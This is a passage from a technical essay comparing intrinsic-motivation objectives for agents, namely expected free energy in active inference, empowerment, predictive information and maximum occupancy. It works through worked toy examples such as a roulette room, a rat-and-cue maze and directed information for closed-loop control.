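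- Approximation makes the updating affordable. Exact Bayesian inference is usually too expensive, so the agent looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions.
- The objective gives every plan a score, which in active inference is the expected free energy.
- Action selection turns the scores into behaviour, for instance by taking the best plan, or by taking better plans more often.

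Biehl and colleagues conclude that active inference can work with objectives other than expected free energy, because the other three components do not depend on which score the agent uses. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) likewise treats expected and variational free energy as separate objectives, one for scoring plans and one for perception and learning, and asks whether a single objective could cover both. Parts of the literature, however, describe expected free energy as having the same form as variational free energy, or even as following from it, which suggests that active inference cannot work with any other objective.

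### What the agent believes about every plan

In this framework the agent remembers all its past observations and actions, written m. Its generative model has parameters Θ, which describe rules of the world that it may not know, such as how reliable a sensor is or where an action leads. For each plan a, the model assigns probabilities to everything the agent is uncertain about:

$$q(o,s,\theta\mid a,m)=q(o,s_{\text{future}}\mid a,s_{\text{now}},\theta)\;q(s_{\text{past}},s_{\text{now}},\theta\mid m)$$

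Biehl and colleagues call this distribution a complete posterior. The first factor, which experience never changes, describes what the plan would lead to if the agent knew the rules and the present state. The second factor contains what the agent has learned so far and doesn't depend on the plan. Each plan has one complete posterior, and together these posteriors contain everything the agent believes about the consequences of its actions.

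Biehl and colleagues require an intrinsic motivation to be a function that takes this whole set of beliefs and one plan as input and returns a number. They say this condition is not sufficient.

Updating the exact beliefs takes a lot of computation because it means summing over every possible history of hidden states. A world with ten states has 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps. Variational approximation removes most of this computation but makes the beliefs overconfident, since it tends to ignore unlikely possibilities. The computation needed to look ahead still grows exponentially with the horizon.

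### Four scores side by side

The fourth objective in the comparison, besides the three already familiar, is knowledge seeking. A knowledge-seeking agent chooses the plan that it expects to teach it the most about the rules of its world. In the notation used here, with higher scores better, the four are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Expected free energy }(-G):\quad&-D[\,Q(O\mid a)\,\|\,P^*(O)\,]-H(O\mid S,a)+I(O;\Theta\mid a)\\
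\text{Knowledge seeking}:\quad&I(O;\Theta\mid a)\\
\text{Predictive information}:\quad&I(O_{\text{early}};O_{\text{late}}\mid a)\\
\text{Empowerment}:\quad&\max_{p(a')}\,I(A';O_T\mid a)
\end{aligned}$$

O stands for all the observations during the plan, and a′ for actions the agent could take after it ends. The first two terms of −G are risk and ambiguity with their signs reversed. The third, often called novelty, appears only in some versions of active inference. It is identical to the knowledge-seeking score, so knowledge seeking is the special case of expected free energy that leaves out risk and ambiguity. Biehl and colleagues mostly set risk aside because it encodes what a designer wants from the agent, and they note that one could add it to any of the other scores.

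The remaining two objectives, predictive information and empowerment, are not related in this way. Both use the agent's predictions of its observations, averaged over hidden states and parameters. Predictive information holds the whole plan fixed, while empowerment varies the later actions and so requires predictions that extend beyond the plan it scores.

A small example shows how much the scores can differ when the beliefs are the same. An agent must enter one of four rooms, where it makes one observation on arrival and another after its next action. It has eight actions, which have an effect only in the room with the buttons.

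- The clock room has a clock with 16 positions that the agent can only watch. It doesn't know where the hand will be.
- In the button room, each action lights its own lamp, and the agent knows which.
- In the signal room, the wiring always produces the same colour, red or green. The agent doesn't know which and thinks them equally likely.
- The foggy room has the same kind of signal with four possible colours, but the agent's camera adds a speck in a random corner of every picture.

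| Room | Knowledge seeking | Novelty minus ambiguity | Predictive information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Buttons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Foggy | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

All values are in bits, and the best room is different under each objective. The second column gives expected free energy without its risk term. If that term were included and the agent preferred all observations equally, the clock room and the foggy room would tie for first.

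### Why this is a shared template

The framework puts the four objectives in one general form, but it doesn't derive any of them from the others, apart from knowledge seeking. Almost any objective fits this form, even maximizing the probability of seeing a red light, because that probability is also a function of the agent's beliefs and a plan. Sharing the form therefore doesn't imply an inequality between two objectives or that they lead to the same actions.

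The methods for forming beliefs transfer between the objectives. Any improvement in how an agent approximates its posterior helps all four, because they all start from the same predictions. The action-selection methods transfer less completely. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a single version of the world from the agent's beliefs and plans as if it were true. Biehl and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be used with objectives that evaluate beliefs about the world's rules, since a knowledge-seeking agent would think it had nothing left to learn.

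Fitting a quantity into the template can also change it. The agent whose two actions each fail 10% of the time has 0.53 bits of one-step predictive information if it always repeats the last result. But in the template, the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions. The first result then cannot influence the second action, so predictive information is zero for every plan.

### Does inference single out one objective?

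An advocate of active inference could accept all this and still reply that only expected free energy makes action selection a form of inference. Biehl and colleagues examine this too. In a slightly simplified form, the quantity that active inference minimises is

$$F=F_{\text{beliefs}}(\varphi)+D[\,r(a)\,\|\,q(a\mid\varphi)\,],\qquad q(a\mid\varphi)\propto2^{\gamma\,\text{Score}(a,\varphi)}$$

Here φ stands for the agent's approximate beliefs, r(a) for the probability that it will choose plan a, and γ for how strongly it favours high scores. The formula works with any score. Biehl and colleagues add that this is not strictly a variational free energy, because φ appears both in the approximation and in the model it approximates. They could not find or build a generative model from which ordinary variational inference would lead directly to the 2015 version.

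If nothing restricts r, the single minimisation of F gives the same result as the ordinary two-step procedure, whatever the score: the agent first finds the best beliefs, then chooses plans according to their scores. This is because the agent can make the divergence D zero, its lowest value, by setting r equal to q.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) supplies part of what Biehl and colleagues could not find. Its main theorem adds two kinds of prior to the generative model, one for preferences and one labelled epistemic. The variational free energy of this larger model equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, so planning with G can be a case of variational inference. But G comes from the added priors, and a prior that favours plans with high empowerment would introduce empowerment in the same way.

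*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), a later text with the same title, explains why the form matters to advocates. Under the free energy principle, all cognition and behaviour come from minimising variational free energy, so the choice of policy should ideally come from inference too. Anyone who doesn't accept the principle doesn't have this reason to prefer G.

Friston and his collaborators still treat expected free energy (G) as more than just one of several possible objectives. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* describes it as "a fairly universal objective function", and *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) interprets it as mutual information with added costs or constraints. However, this mutual information is the information gain, not the quantity that empowerment maximises.

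### A later agent with an exchangeable objective

Biehl and colleagues proposed exchanging objectives within the same kind of agent but ran no experiments. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote carried out a version of this in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, giving three agents the same way of updating beliefs but different objectives: expected free energy, empowerment and maximum occupancy. Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz had compared the same three objectives in a 2023 workshop paper, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*.

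The agents live on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. They see their position and energy, but must stand on a source to learn whether it has food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote prove that the exact Bayesian update also minimises variational free energy in this grid. The occupancy agent therefore updates its beliefs exactly as an active inference agent would, although its objective contains no free energy. This supports treating inference and objective as separate.

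However, the agents differ in planning horizon as well as objective. The occupancy and active inference agents look about 100 steps ahead, while the empowerment agent looks only five. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences, and the program has to evaluate all of them for each state and belief. With ten steps, there would be nearly 10 million sequences.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found empowerment qualitatively similar to active inference, since both agents stayed near a single source. The sources are eight moves apart, so an empowerment agent at one cannot reach the other within its horizon. This short horizon may be enough to explain why the empowerment agent stayed near one source.

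### Empowerment inside a free-energy agent

One could also leave the objective alone and measure what happens to empowerment while an agent minimises free energy. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, take this approach as part of a proposal for measuring agency in AI systems. Polani and Friston are both among the co-authors. The paper distinguishes several kinds of empowerment:

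| Kind | Probabilities linking actions to observations | Actions considered |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The true ones | Any mixture |
| Subjective | The ones the agent believes | Any mixture |
| Potential | Either | Any mixture |
| Actual | Either | Only those that the agent's goals leave open |
| True | What the agent can really do | No working definition yet |

An agent that wrongly believes two buttons light different lamps, when neither does anything, has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. Wilson and colleagues use an example from Polani to distinguish potential from actual empowerment. A footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next. But a footballer who wants to score and faces an open goal has only one option, so their actual empowerment is small.

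They hypothesize that exploration increases empowerment. An action that reduces uncertainty about hidden states or about the rules should lead to a state of higher empowerment, so designers would not need to add empowerment as an objective. They test this with subjective potential empowerment.

#### The maze

The test is a simplified version of the maze with the rat and the cue. The agent can go left, go right or look at the cue. Cheese is equally likely to be on either side, with an electric shock on the other, and the cue reliably shows which side has the cheese. Once the agent goes left or right, it is trapped there and sees the same thing forever. The agent likes cheese, dislikes shocks and plans one step ahead. Wilson and colleagues set its beliefs by hand to match the true rules, then calculated one-step empowerment in three situations.

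| Situation | Distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| After looking at the cue | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| After going left or right | 1 | 0 bits |

At the start, left and right each give an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. After the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results.

This rise comes entirely from what the agent learns. An agent that knew where the cheese was would have 1.58 bits of empowerment from the beginning, because its three actions would have three different results. On the endless grid, too, an agent gains empowerment by learning where it starts.

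The score also depends on how the formula averages. The empowerment formula in Biehl and colleagues' framework averages over what the cue might show before calculating the capacity, so looking at the cue scores 1 bit instead of 1.58. An agent using that score would see no benefit in the cue's information.

#### When does information raise empowerment?

Part of the hypothesis holds generally. Mutual information is a convex function of the channel, so the capacity of an average of several channels never exceeds the average of their capacities. Therefore, if an agent's model is correct and gathering information has no other effect, new information cannot lower its empowerment on average.

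A particular discovery can still lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose one button always lights lamp 1, and another lights lamp 2 if it is connected and lamp 1 otherwise. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent's empowerment is 0.32 bits. Finding out whether the second button is connected raises this to 1 bit if it is and lowers it to 0 if it isn't, an average of 0.5 bits.

If an agent's model is wrong, learning the truth is sometimes certain to lower its subjective empowerment, as when the agent with two dead buttons discovers that they are dead. Learning alone doesn't change objective empowerment. Both points are a problem for *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), which argues that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, and that gains in empowerment lead to a more accurate model. The first claim seems to fit only true empowerment,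 which still lacks a definition. The second fails for an agent that walks from a corner of a familiar grid to the middle, because its empowerment rises although it learns nothing.

An agent can also lose its freedom of movement by exploring. If the cue were in a room with no way out, it would be just as informative, so an agent that planned one step ahead would still go there, and its empowerment would fall from 1 bit to zero.

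#### How much depends on the description of the maze

Wilson and colleagues report that looking at the cue has an information gain of 1 bit, and that going left or right has none. This depends on their choice of hidden states. They assign left and right a single hidden state, in which cheese and shock are equally likely. But an agent that goes right and finds cheese has learned where the cheese is. If the location of the cheese were a hidden state, all three actions would have an information gain of 1 bit. An agent that plans one step ahead would then have no reason from information alone to choose the cue, and its choice would depend on its preferences.

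Wilson and colleagues themselves point out a similar problem with empowerment. In the version of the maze that comes with pymdp, a software package for active inference, the agent separately observes its position, its reward and the context, which makes 24 possible combinations. Each action then leads to different observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and the cue can't raise it.

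They suggest counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences, here the reward. In their maze, this again gives 1 bit before the cue and 1.58 bits after it. But empowerment would then depend on the agent's preferences, whereas Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that did not need a task.

The paper also uses these values to sort agents into zero, intermediate and high agency, and recommends different ways of governing AI systems in each group. Only external constraints would work on an agent with zero empowerment, while one with high empowerment would need controls that act on its preferences. The maze is weak support for this, because one agent can pass through all three categories in two moves, which suggests that empowerment here describes the agent's situation more than the agent itself.

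#### The second move

An agent that sought high empowerment would make the same first move as Wilson and colleagues' free-energy agent, since looking at the cue leads to 1.58 bits of empowerment and the alternatives lead to zero. Once the agents know where the cheese is, the free-energy agent goes to it and is trapped there, so its empowerment drops to zero. The empowerment-seeking agent instead keeps looking at the cue, because any other move would take away all its options.

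The second move shows that the objectives are not equivalent, because equivalent objectives would lead to the same choice every time. The first move shows only that curiosity about hidden states and a preference for open options can favor the same action when the informative action also leaves the agent free to move. Even then, Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that prefers to see the same thing repeatedly, or that draws wrong conclusions, could go left or right first and immediately lose its empowerment.

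## Does randomness the agent cannot control count as freedom?

In the maze, the free-energy agent and the empowerment-seeking agent made the same first move, then chose different second moves. If randomness never goes away, they can differ from the first move. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two rooms and then stay in it. It always sees which cell it is in, and it knows the rules of both rooms.

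- The control room has four cells, and the agent has four actions. Each action always leads to its own cell, wherever the agent was before.
- The roulette room has 16 cells. The agent has the same four actions, but every step lands it on one of the 16 cells at random, whatever it does.

The roulette room has far more variety, but none of it is up to the agent.

### Scoring the two rooms

In the control room the agent can choose which of four cells it enters next, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the roulette room the next cell carries no information about the action, so empowerment is 0 bits. A longer horizon changes neither value, because in the control room only the last action determines the final cell.

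An agent that acts at random in the control room is equally likely to land on any of four cells, so the next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. In the roulette room it is equally likely to land on any of 16 cells, and the entropy is 4 bits. Over ten steps the path entropies are 20 and 40 bits, so an agent that seeks path entropy would pick the roulette room. Kappen's objection doesn't apply here because it requires equally strong noise in every state, and the randomness differs between the rooms.

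Kappen's formula also gives the direction of any force that remains after his objection. With Gaussian noise, path entropy varies only with the strength of the noise, so the force pushes towards noisier futures. In one dimension, doubling the noise's standard deviation adds exactly 1 bit of entropy per step. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, but each step still adds 1 bit, so the pull towards noise grows without limit as the time step shrinks.

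In the control room, the agent can reach the maximum one-step predictive information of 2 bits by cycling through the four cells in a fixed order, so that the present cell determines the next. In the roulette room, the next cell is independent of the present one, so predictive information is 0 bits under any policy.

Empowerment and predictive information thus favour the same room but score behaviour inside it differently. Choosing among the four actions with equal probability attains the 2 bits of empowerment. An agent that acted this way would have zero predictive information, because its past cells would not help predict its next one, whereas the agent that cycles has 2 bits. An empowerment-seeking agent has no reason to do either, since all four cells have the same empowerment.

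For occupancy, the reward per step is the entropy of the action plus β times the entropy of the outcome once the action is known (with α = 1). In both rooms the agent does best by choosing evenly among its four actions, which gives 2 bits of action entropy. In the control room the action determines the outcome, so the reward is 2 bits for every β. In the roulette room the reward is 2 + 4β bits, which is 2 for β = 0, 6 for β = 1 and −2 for β = −1.

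The tie at β = 0 depends on the number of useless buttons in the roulette room. With a fifth button, the room's reward would be log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits and the agent would prefer that room. Setting β to −1 ranks the rooms as empowerment does, but gives the wrong value for one of them. Setting β to −½ gives the right value for both, but only because the wheel has 16 cells. With four cells, β would have to be −1 to get both right.

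Expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity, and ambiguity is zero here because the agent sees its cell. Suppose the agent prefers all 20 cells equally. An action in the control room leads to one cell for certain, so its risk is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. An action in the roulette room leads to any of 16 cells with equal probability, so its risk is log₂(20/16) = 0.32 bits. The agent minimizes expected free energy, so it enters the roulette room.

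| Measure, in bits | Control room | Roulette room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | control |
| Entropy of the next cell, acting at random | 2 | 4 | roulette |
| Best one-step predictive information | 2 | 0 | control |
| Occupancy per step, β = 0 | 2 | 2 | either |
| Occupancy per step, β = 1 | 2 | 6 | roulette |
| Occupancy per step, β = −1 | 2 | −2 | control |
| Expected free energy of one action (lower is better) | 4.32 | 0.32 | roulette |

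### Equal preference is not indifference

The last row differs by 4 bits between the two rooms, even though the agent likes all the cells equally and its expected utility is −4.32 bits in both. The difference is information gain, because the agent finds out where the wheel has put it. Nobody could have known that position beforehand, and the information will be out of date one step later.

Risk is lowest when the agent's predicted outcomes are as spread out as its preferences, so an equal preference for 20 cells acts as a wish to be scattered over them. To reverse the choice, the agent has to prefer the control room's cells strongly. If they receive a share c of the total preference, divided equally, the two values are

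$$G_{\text{control}}=2-\log_2 c,\qquad G_{\text{roulette}}=-\log_2(1-c)$$

These are equal at c = 0.8. At c = 0.9, the control room has the lower value, 2.15 bits against 3.32 for the roulette room, so the agent chooses it. For the agent to make that choice, each control cell must be more than 16 times as attractive as each roulette cell, and each extra bit of randomness on the wheel would double that factor.

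Subtracting policy entropy, as generalised free energy does, lowers each room's score by 2 bits and leaves the gap unchanged. Even the version from which Friston and colleagues derive empowerment favours the roulette room, which scores 0.32 bits against 2.32 for the other room (lower is better). Their derivation requires all policies to be equally risky, which is true within each room but not between the two.

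The result also depends on where the modeller puts the randomness. Suppose the wheel is replaced with a single cell and a screen that shows one of 16 random pictures at each step, and the agent prefers all 20 possible observations equally. Risk over observations is still 0.32 bits, but the pictures are now readings of one unchanging state, which adds 4 bits of ambiguity. The total is 4.32 bits, the same as in the control room. Empowerment is zero for both the wheel and the screen. Kiefer similarly points out that in the early comparisons of occupancy with active inference, the agents saw the full state, so the ambiguity term had no effect.

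Simulations often use a nearly uniform preference. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use one to give the agent's preferences as little structure as possible, with a low weight only on the state of zero energy. With their parameters, this preference isn't neutral. Whether a source has food changes with probability 0.2 at each step, so an agent that stays on a source faces 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its next energy level. This lowers its risk by 0.72 bits compared with an ordinary cell. Ambiguity is also 1 bit lower there, because the agent can see whether that source has food. Apart from hunger, then, about two-fifths of the immediate advantage of standing on a source comes from random changes in food that the agent can't influence.

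### Simulated agents that seek out noise

The closest published test of the two rooms is in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source. Any action in the noisy room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place. Away from the walls, this gives nine equally likely outcomes, or 3.17 bits of entropy per step.

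Among agents with β above zero, those with a larger β spent more time in the noisy room, while more far-sighted ones (γ closer to 1) spent less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain that an agent can't reliably reach food there, and that a far-sighted agent takes the risk of starving into account.

A trapdoor in the roulette room reproduces this pattern. Suppose one of the 16 cells is fatal and death has a value of zero, so the agent survives each step with probability 15/16. With β = 1, the values of the rooms are

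$$V_{\text{control}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{roulette}}=\frac{6}{1-\tfrac{15}{16}\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9 the roulette room is worth 38 bits and the control room 20, but at γ = 0.99 the values are 83 and 200. The control room becomes worth more at γ ≈ 0.97. An active inference agent behaves similarly if it assigns death a preferred probability of 10⁻⁶ and splits the rest equally among the other 19 cells. When it plans one step ahead, it chooses the roulette room despite the 1-in-16 chance of dying, because G is lower there (1.23 bits, against 4.25 in the control room). When it plans indefinitely with γ = 0.99, total G is about 1,730 bits in the roulette room and 425 in the control room, so it chooses the control room.

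In these models, the agent thus stops favoring randomness when it threatens the agent's survival. If the randomness is harmless, foresight makes no difference, and with β = 1 the original roulette room has three times the value of the control room for every γ.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same two pressures in a cart with a pole. In the right half of the track, the cart's chosen push failed with probability η, so no force acted. Agents with a larger β spent more time on the noisy side, even though this could shorten their lives considerably. Agents with β = 0 avoided it more as η rose. Agents with β = 1 spent the most time there at an intermediate η, which the researchers call a form of stochastic resonance. Part of the reason is probably simply that a push that fails half the time has the most uncertain result, at 1 bit, while one that always fails is as predictable as one that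 always works. The researchers' four-legged robot also moved towards noise as β increased and away from it when the noise was strong enough to knock it over.

In another experiment, an agent can open or close a fence that confines a pet, which moves at random. With β = 0 the agent leaves the fence open about half the time. With β = 1 it almost always leaves it open, because the pet's position is part of the state and a roaming pet makes the state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent would do the same for a leaf blown by the wind, because the formula does not distinguish another creature's freedom from noise.

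### The noisy-TV problem

Reinforcement learning researchers call this attraction the noisy-TV problem. It affects curious agents, which receive a reward whenever their predictions fail. An agent that has learned the rules of both rooms perfectly still can't predict the wheel. Its average prediction error, measured as surprisal, is 0 bits in the control room and 4 bits in the roulette room. These are the outcome entropies that β multiplies in the occupancy formula, so a curious agent is close to an occupancy agent with a large β.

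*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea in a simulated maze with a television that changed channel at random when the agent acted. The television drastically slowed learning, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. According to the study, a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world can make something just as unpredictable for the agent as true randomness does.

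Suppose the wheel in the roulette room actually visits the 16 cells in a fixed order, like the clock that the agent could only watch, and the agent learns the order. Empowerment stays at zero and predictive information rises to 4 bits, as with the clock. Expected free energy rises from 0.32 to 4.32 bits, and occupancy with β = 1 falls from 6 bits to 2, so neither measure favours the roulette room any longer.

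More recent evidence suggests that the size of the problem varies. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent given a bonus for unfamiliar observations with one that learns to reach a given goal, in a grid with one noisy room. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, but its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other agent, so the extra time did little harm in this small grid.

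#### Remedies

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which the agent could remove by learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of data removes. Most remedies depend on telling the two apart. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first remedy dates from 1991, when curious agents were first proposed. It rewards a fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. The agent then loses interest in a noisy television, because its predictions of the screen never improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a new version of this approach.

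Other remedies keep the prediction error but try to remove the noise from it. The 2021 paper estimates how much of the error is aleatoric (due to inherent randomness), so that the agent can discount that part. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives the agent's model a representation of the unpredictable part of each outcome, formed after the outcome occurs. Any remaining error then reflects gaps in the agent's understanding.

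Inverse-dynamics features are closest to empowerment. The agent learns to infer its own action from the observations before and after it, and predicts only the features that help it do so. It can therefore ignore a television that flickers by itself. But the method fails if the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on whether the agent pressed the button.

Empowerment gives a different result for the remote control. If the agent in the roulette room also has a "stay" action, which keeps it in its present cell, it can choose whether to spin the wheel. If it is in the same cell afterwards, it probably stayed, although a spin has a 1-in-16 chance of returning it there. The capacity of this channel is 0.83 bits, and it could not exceed 1 bit however many cells the wheel had, because the agent has only two distinguishable choices. Empowerment therefore counts the choice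 of whether to spin but not the variety of results, whereas the prediction error of a spin grows with the number of cells.

None of these remedies turns a curious agent into an empowerment-seeking one. They aim to remove the reward for a roulette room the agent fully understands, but a fully understood control room gives no reward either, so a curious agent with a perfect remedy would be indifferent between the two. The noisy-TV literature is therefore good evidence that seeking uncontrollable randomness is a bad way to learn, but it is not evidence that control is valuable for its own sake.

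### What the measure is for

An account of what the measure is for could settle whether randomness the agent cannot control counts as freedom. More simulations of the same objectives would only confirm the figures in the table, which are not in dispute.

Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a measure of preparedness, which they treat as a stand-in for an organism's future fitness. They observe that most people would think it better to own a corkscrew, even without a bottle to open. Tiomkin and colleagues also think the measure should reflect what the agent brings about intentionally and leave out passive diffusion. If this is the purpose, the randomness in the roulette room should not count, because the agent cannot control it. But Salge and colleagues also treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. The agent in the roulette room has zero empowerment, yet it is alive and sees something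 new at almost every step.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat occupancy as the goal of behaviour, so it can't be judged by how well it serves some further purpose. Whether animals like outcomes they can't control, and how much, is then an empirical question. The researchers note that people prefer noisy televisions under some conditions, and that a suitable β and γ would reproduce this preference. But other values would reproduce avoidance, so such findings help to estimate β more than they support the principle.

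In active inference, preferences are supposed to describe the states in which a particular kind of organism stays alive. Few organisms occupy all their possible states equally often, so a defender can fairly say that the problem in the example is the uniform preference. But the choice between the rooms then depends on the organism's preferences, and expected free energy does not determine in general whether uncontrolled randomness is good.

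Preparedness also needs a more exact definition, because the better room depends on when the agent has to reach its goal. Suppose that after the agent has chosen a room, someone names one of the 20 cells at random as its goal. If the agent has to be there on the next step, it succeeds 20% of the time in the control room, where it can reach four of the cells without fail, and 5% of the time in the roulette room. But if it only has to pass through the goal within ten steps, its chance is 38% in the roulette room and still 20% in the control room. The roulette room is better for any limit of five steps or more. An animal therefore needs control if it must be in the right place at the right moment, but may do better with random movement if it only has to come across something eventually.

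## Does it matter whether the agent can react along the way?

Ordinary empowerment scores plans that the agent fixes in advance. Fixing the plan makes no difference in the roulette room, because the wheel spins after each action and the agent can't influence where it stops. But an agent often has time to respond to a random event, and ordinary empowerment then understates its control. Control theory is largely about such responses, which engineers call feedback.

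### What a fixed plan misses

Suppose an agent on a ring of four cells can move forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells at each of two steps. During the first step, wind also carries it forward by 0 to 3 cells, all equally likely. If the agent fixes both moves in advance, it is equally likely to end in any of the four cells whatever it plans, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can see where the wind has put it before choosing the second move, it can finish in any cell it wants, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Looking would not help if the wind blew during the second step instead, because the agent would have no move left to correct for it.

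An empowerment-seeking agent already reacts in one sense, because it looks again after every real move. But Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, point out that it scores states using imagined action sequences that are fixed in advance. It therefore values each state as if it could not react to what it would see along the way.

Ignoring the agent's ability to react can send it to the wrong place. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square with a checkerboard pattern. On one colour only the left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a cell from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that acts without observing its position soon loses track of which colour it is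 on. The researchers calculated ordinary empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. Agents that could react learned to travel safely to different parts of the square.

Gregor and colleagues replaced action sequences with options, which are small policies that each have a stopping rule. They measured the information between the agent's choice of option and the state where it stops. One of their two algorithms uses a fixed list of options, and with 30 options this information cannot exceed log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits. The other has no such list, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that its reward is biased in environments with randomness, which is where reacting matters.

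Tiomkin, Salge and Polani instead build feedback into the definition of empowerment and derive equations for computing its exact value in discrete worlds. They test this version on a windy bridge, in a hallway with obstacles and noise, and in a race against an opponent that sometimes interferes, and report that it is more robust than the open-loop version.

### Directed information

When an agent can react to what it observes, the mutual information between its actions and observations no longer measures its influence, as with the unconnected dial that matched the clock. Suppose the agent sets that dial to match the latest picture on a screen, which shows one of 16 pictures at random at each step. The first setting comes before any picture, but each of the next nine shares 4 bits with the picture before it. Over ten steps, the actions and observations share 36 bits, even though the dial doesn't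 affect the screen.

The information theorist James Massey introduced a remedy in 1990, called directed information:

$$I(A\to O)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(A_0,\dots,A_{t-1};\,O_t\mid O_1,\dots,O_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation to someone who has seen all the earlier observations. For the unconnected dial, every term is zero. The information in the other direction, from observations to later actions, is 36 bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 proof that the two directions always add up to the ordinary mutual information.

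Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can produce, where each action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form, with the whole path of states as the output, and argue that it is never below the open-loop value. The maximum is taken over all policies, including those that ignore what the agent sees. For these policies, directed information equals the mutual information between the actions and the whole path. The path includes the final state, so it carries at least as much information about the actions as the final state does.

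If the agent sees the full state, the closed-loop value also has a recursive form:

$$\mathcal E^{\text{closed}}_T(s)=\max_{p(a)}\Big\{I(A;S'\mid s)+\mathbb E\big[\mathcal E^{\text{closed}}_{T-1}(S')\big]\Big\}$$

where S′ is the next state and the value at horizon zero is zero. The agent weighs the information it can send now against the information it will be able to send later. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, derive a recursion of this type for the information between agent and environment, and combine it with the usual recursion for rewards. A recursion avoids having to list every action sequence.

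#### Two changes at once

Unlike ordinary empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' definition lets the agent react and counts every state along the way. A simplified version of the dangerous grid helps separate the two effects. An agent has four buttons, and before each press a light turns red or green at random. On green, buttons 1 and 2 each light their own lamp, while 3 and 4 kill the agent. On red, buttons 3 and 4 are safe instead.

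| World | Last observation, fixed plan | Last observation, reacting | All observations, fixed plan | All observations, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy ring, 2 steps | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Endless grid, 5 steps | 5.93 | 5.93 | 11.61 | 11.61 |
| Buttons and light, 10 steps | 0.002 | 1.58 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

On the ring, reacting makes no difference if all observations count, because someone who sees the whole path can subtract the effect of the wind. On the grid, nothing is random, so the agent learns nothing along the way that it couldn't have predicted. The closed-loop value is still nearly twice the ordinary one, because routes that end in the same cell count as different outcomes.

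With the buttons, each press in a fixed plan has a 50% chance of killing the agent, so it survives all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. An agent that watches the light can stay alive indefinitely and choose between two lamps at each step, so reacting matters here under either way of counting.

Anyone comparing published values therefore has to check both choices. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that the closed-loop and open-loop values are equal in their deterministic example, where a person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. Both values are 9 bits if the whole path counts. They are 6 bits if only the final position of the switches counts, because the order of the flips then makes no difference.

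Abel and colleagues overlook the same difference. They generalise directed information to any window of actions and any window of observations, and claim that for agents with fixed plans their definition reduces to Klyubin and colleagues' definition. But their proof gives the information between the actions and all the observations, whereas Klyubin and colleagues count only the last observation. On the endless grid these are 11.61 and 5.93 bits. Narrowing the observation window to the last step doesn't recover the original either, because their measure then takes the earlier observations as known, which leaves only the effect of the last move, 2.32 bits.

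### Plasticity, the same quantity in reverse

Abel and colleagues use directed information mainly to define an agent's plasticity, how much its observations influence its actions. Their model treats the agent and the environment as the same kind of object, a rule that turns a history into the next signal. Swapping the two turns the agent's plasticity into the environment's empowerment. This identity follows directly from the definitions, so it doesn't make either quantity easier to calculate.

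Their second result is a trade-off. Because the two directions of information add up to the mutual information, and the mutual information can't exceed the capacity of the signals themselves, an agent can't have the highest possible value of both over the same stretch of time. With 16 pictures, 16 dial settings and ten steps, the sum is at most 40 bits. (The printed formula counts the ten steps as nine and gives 36. An agent that sets the picture at random with a working dial would exceed that.)

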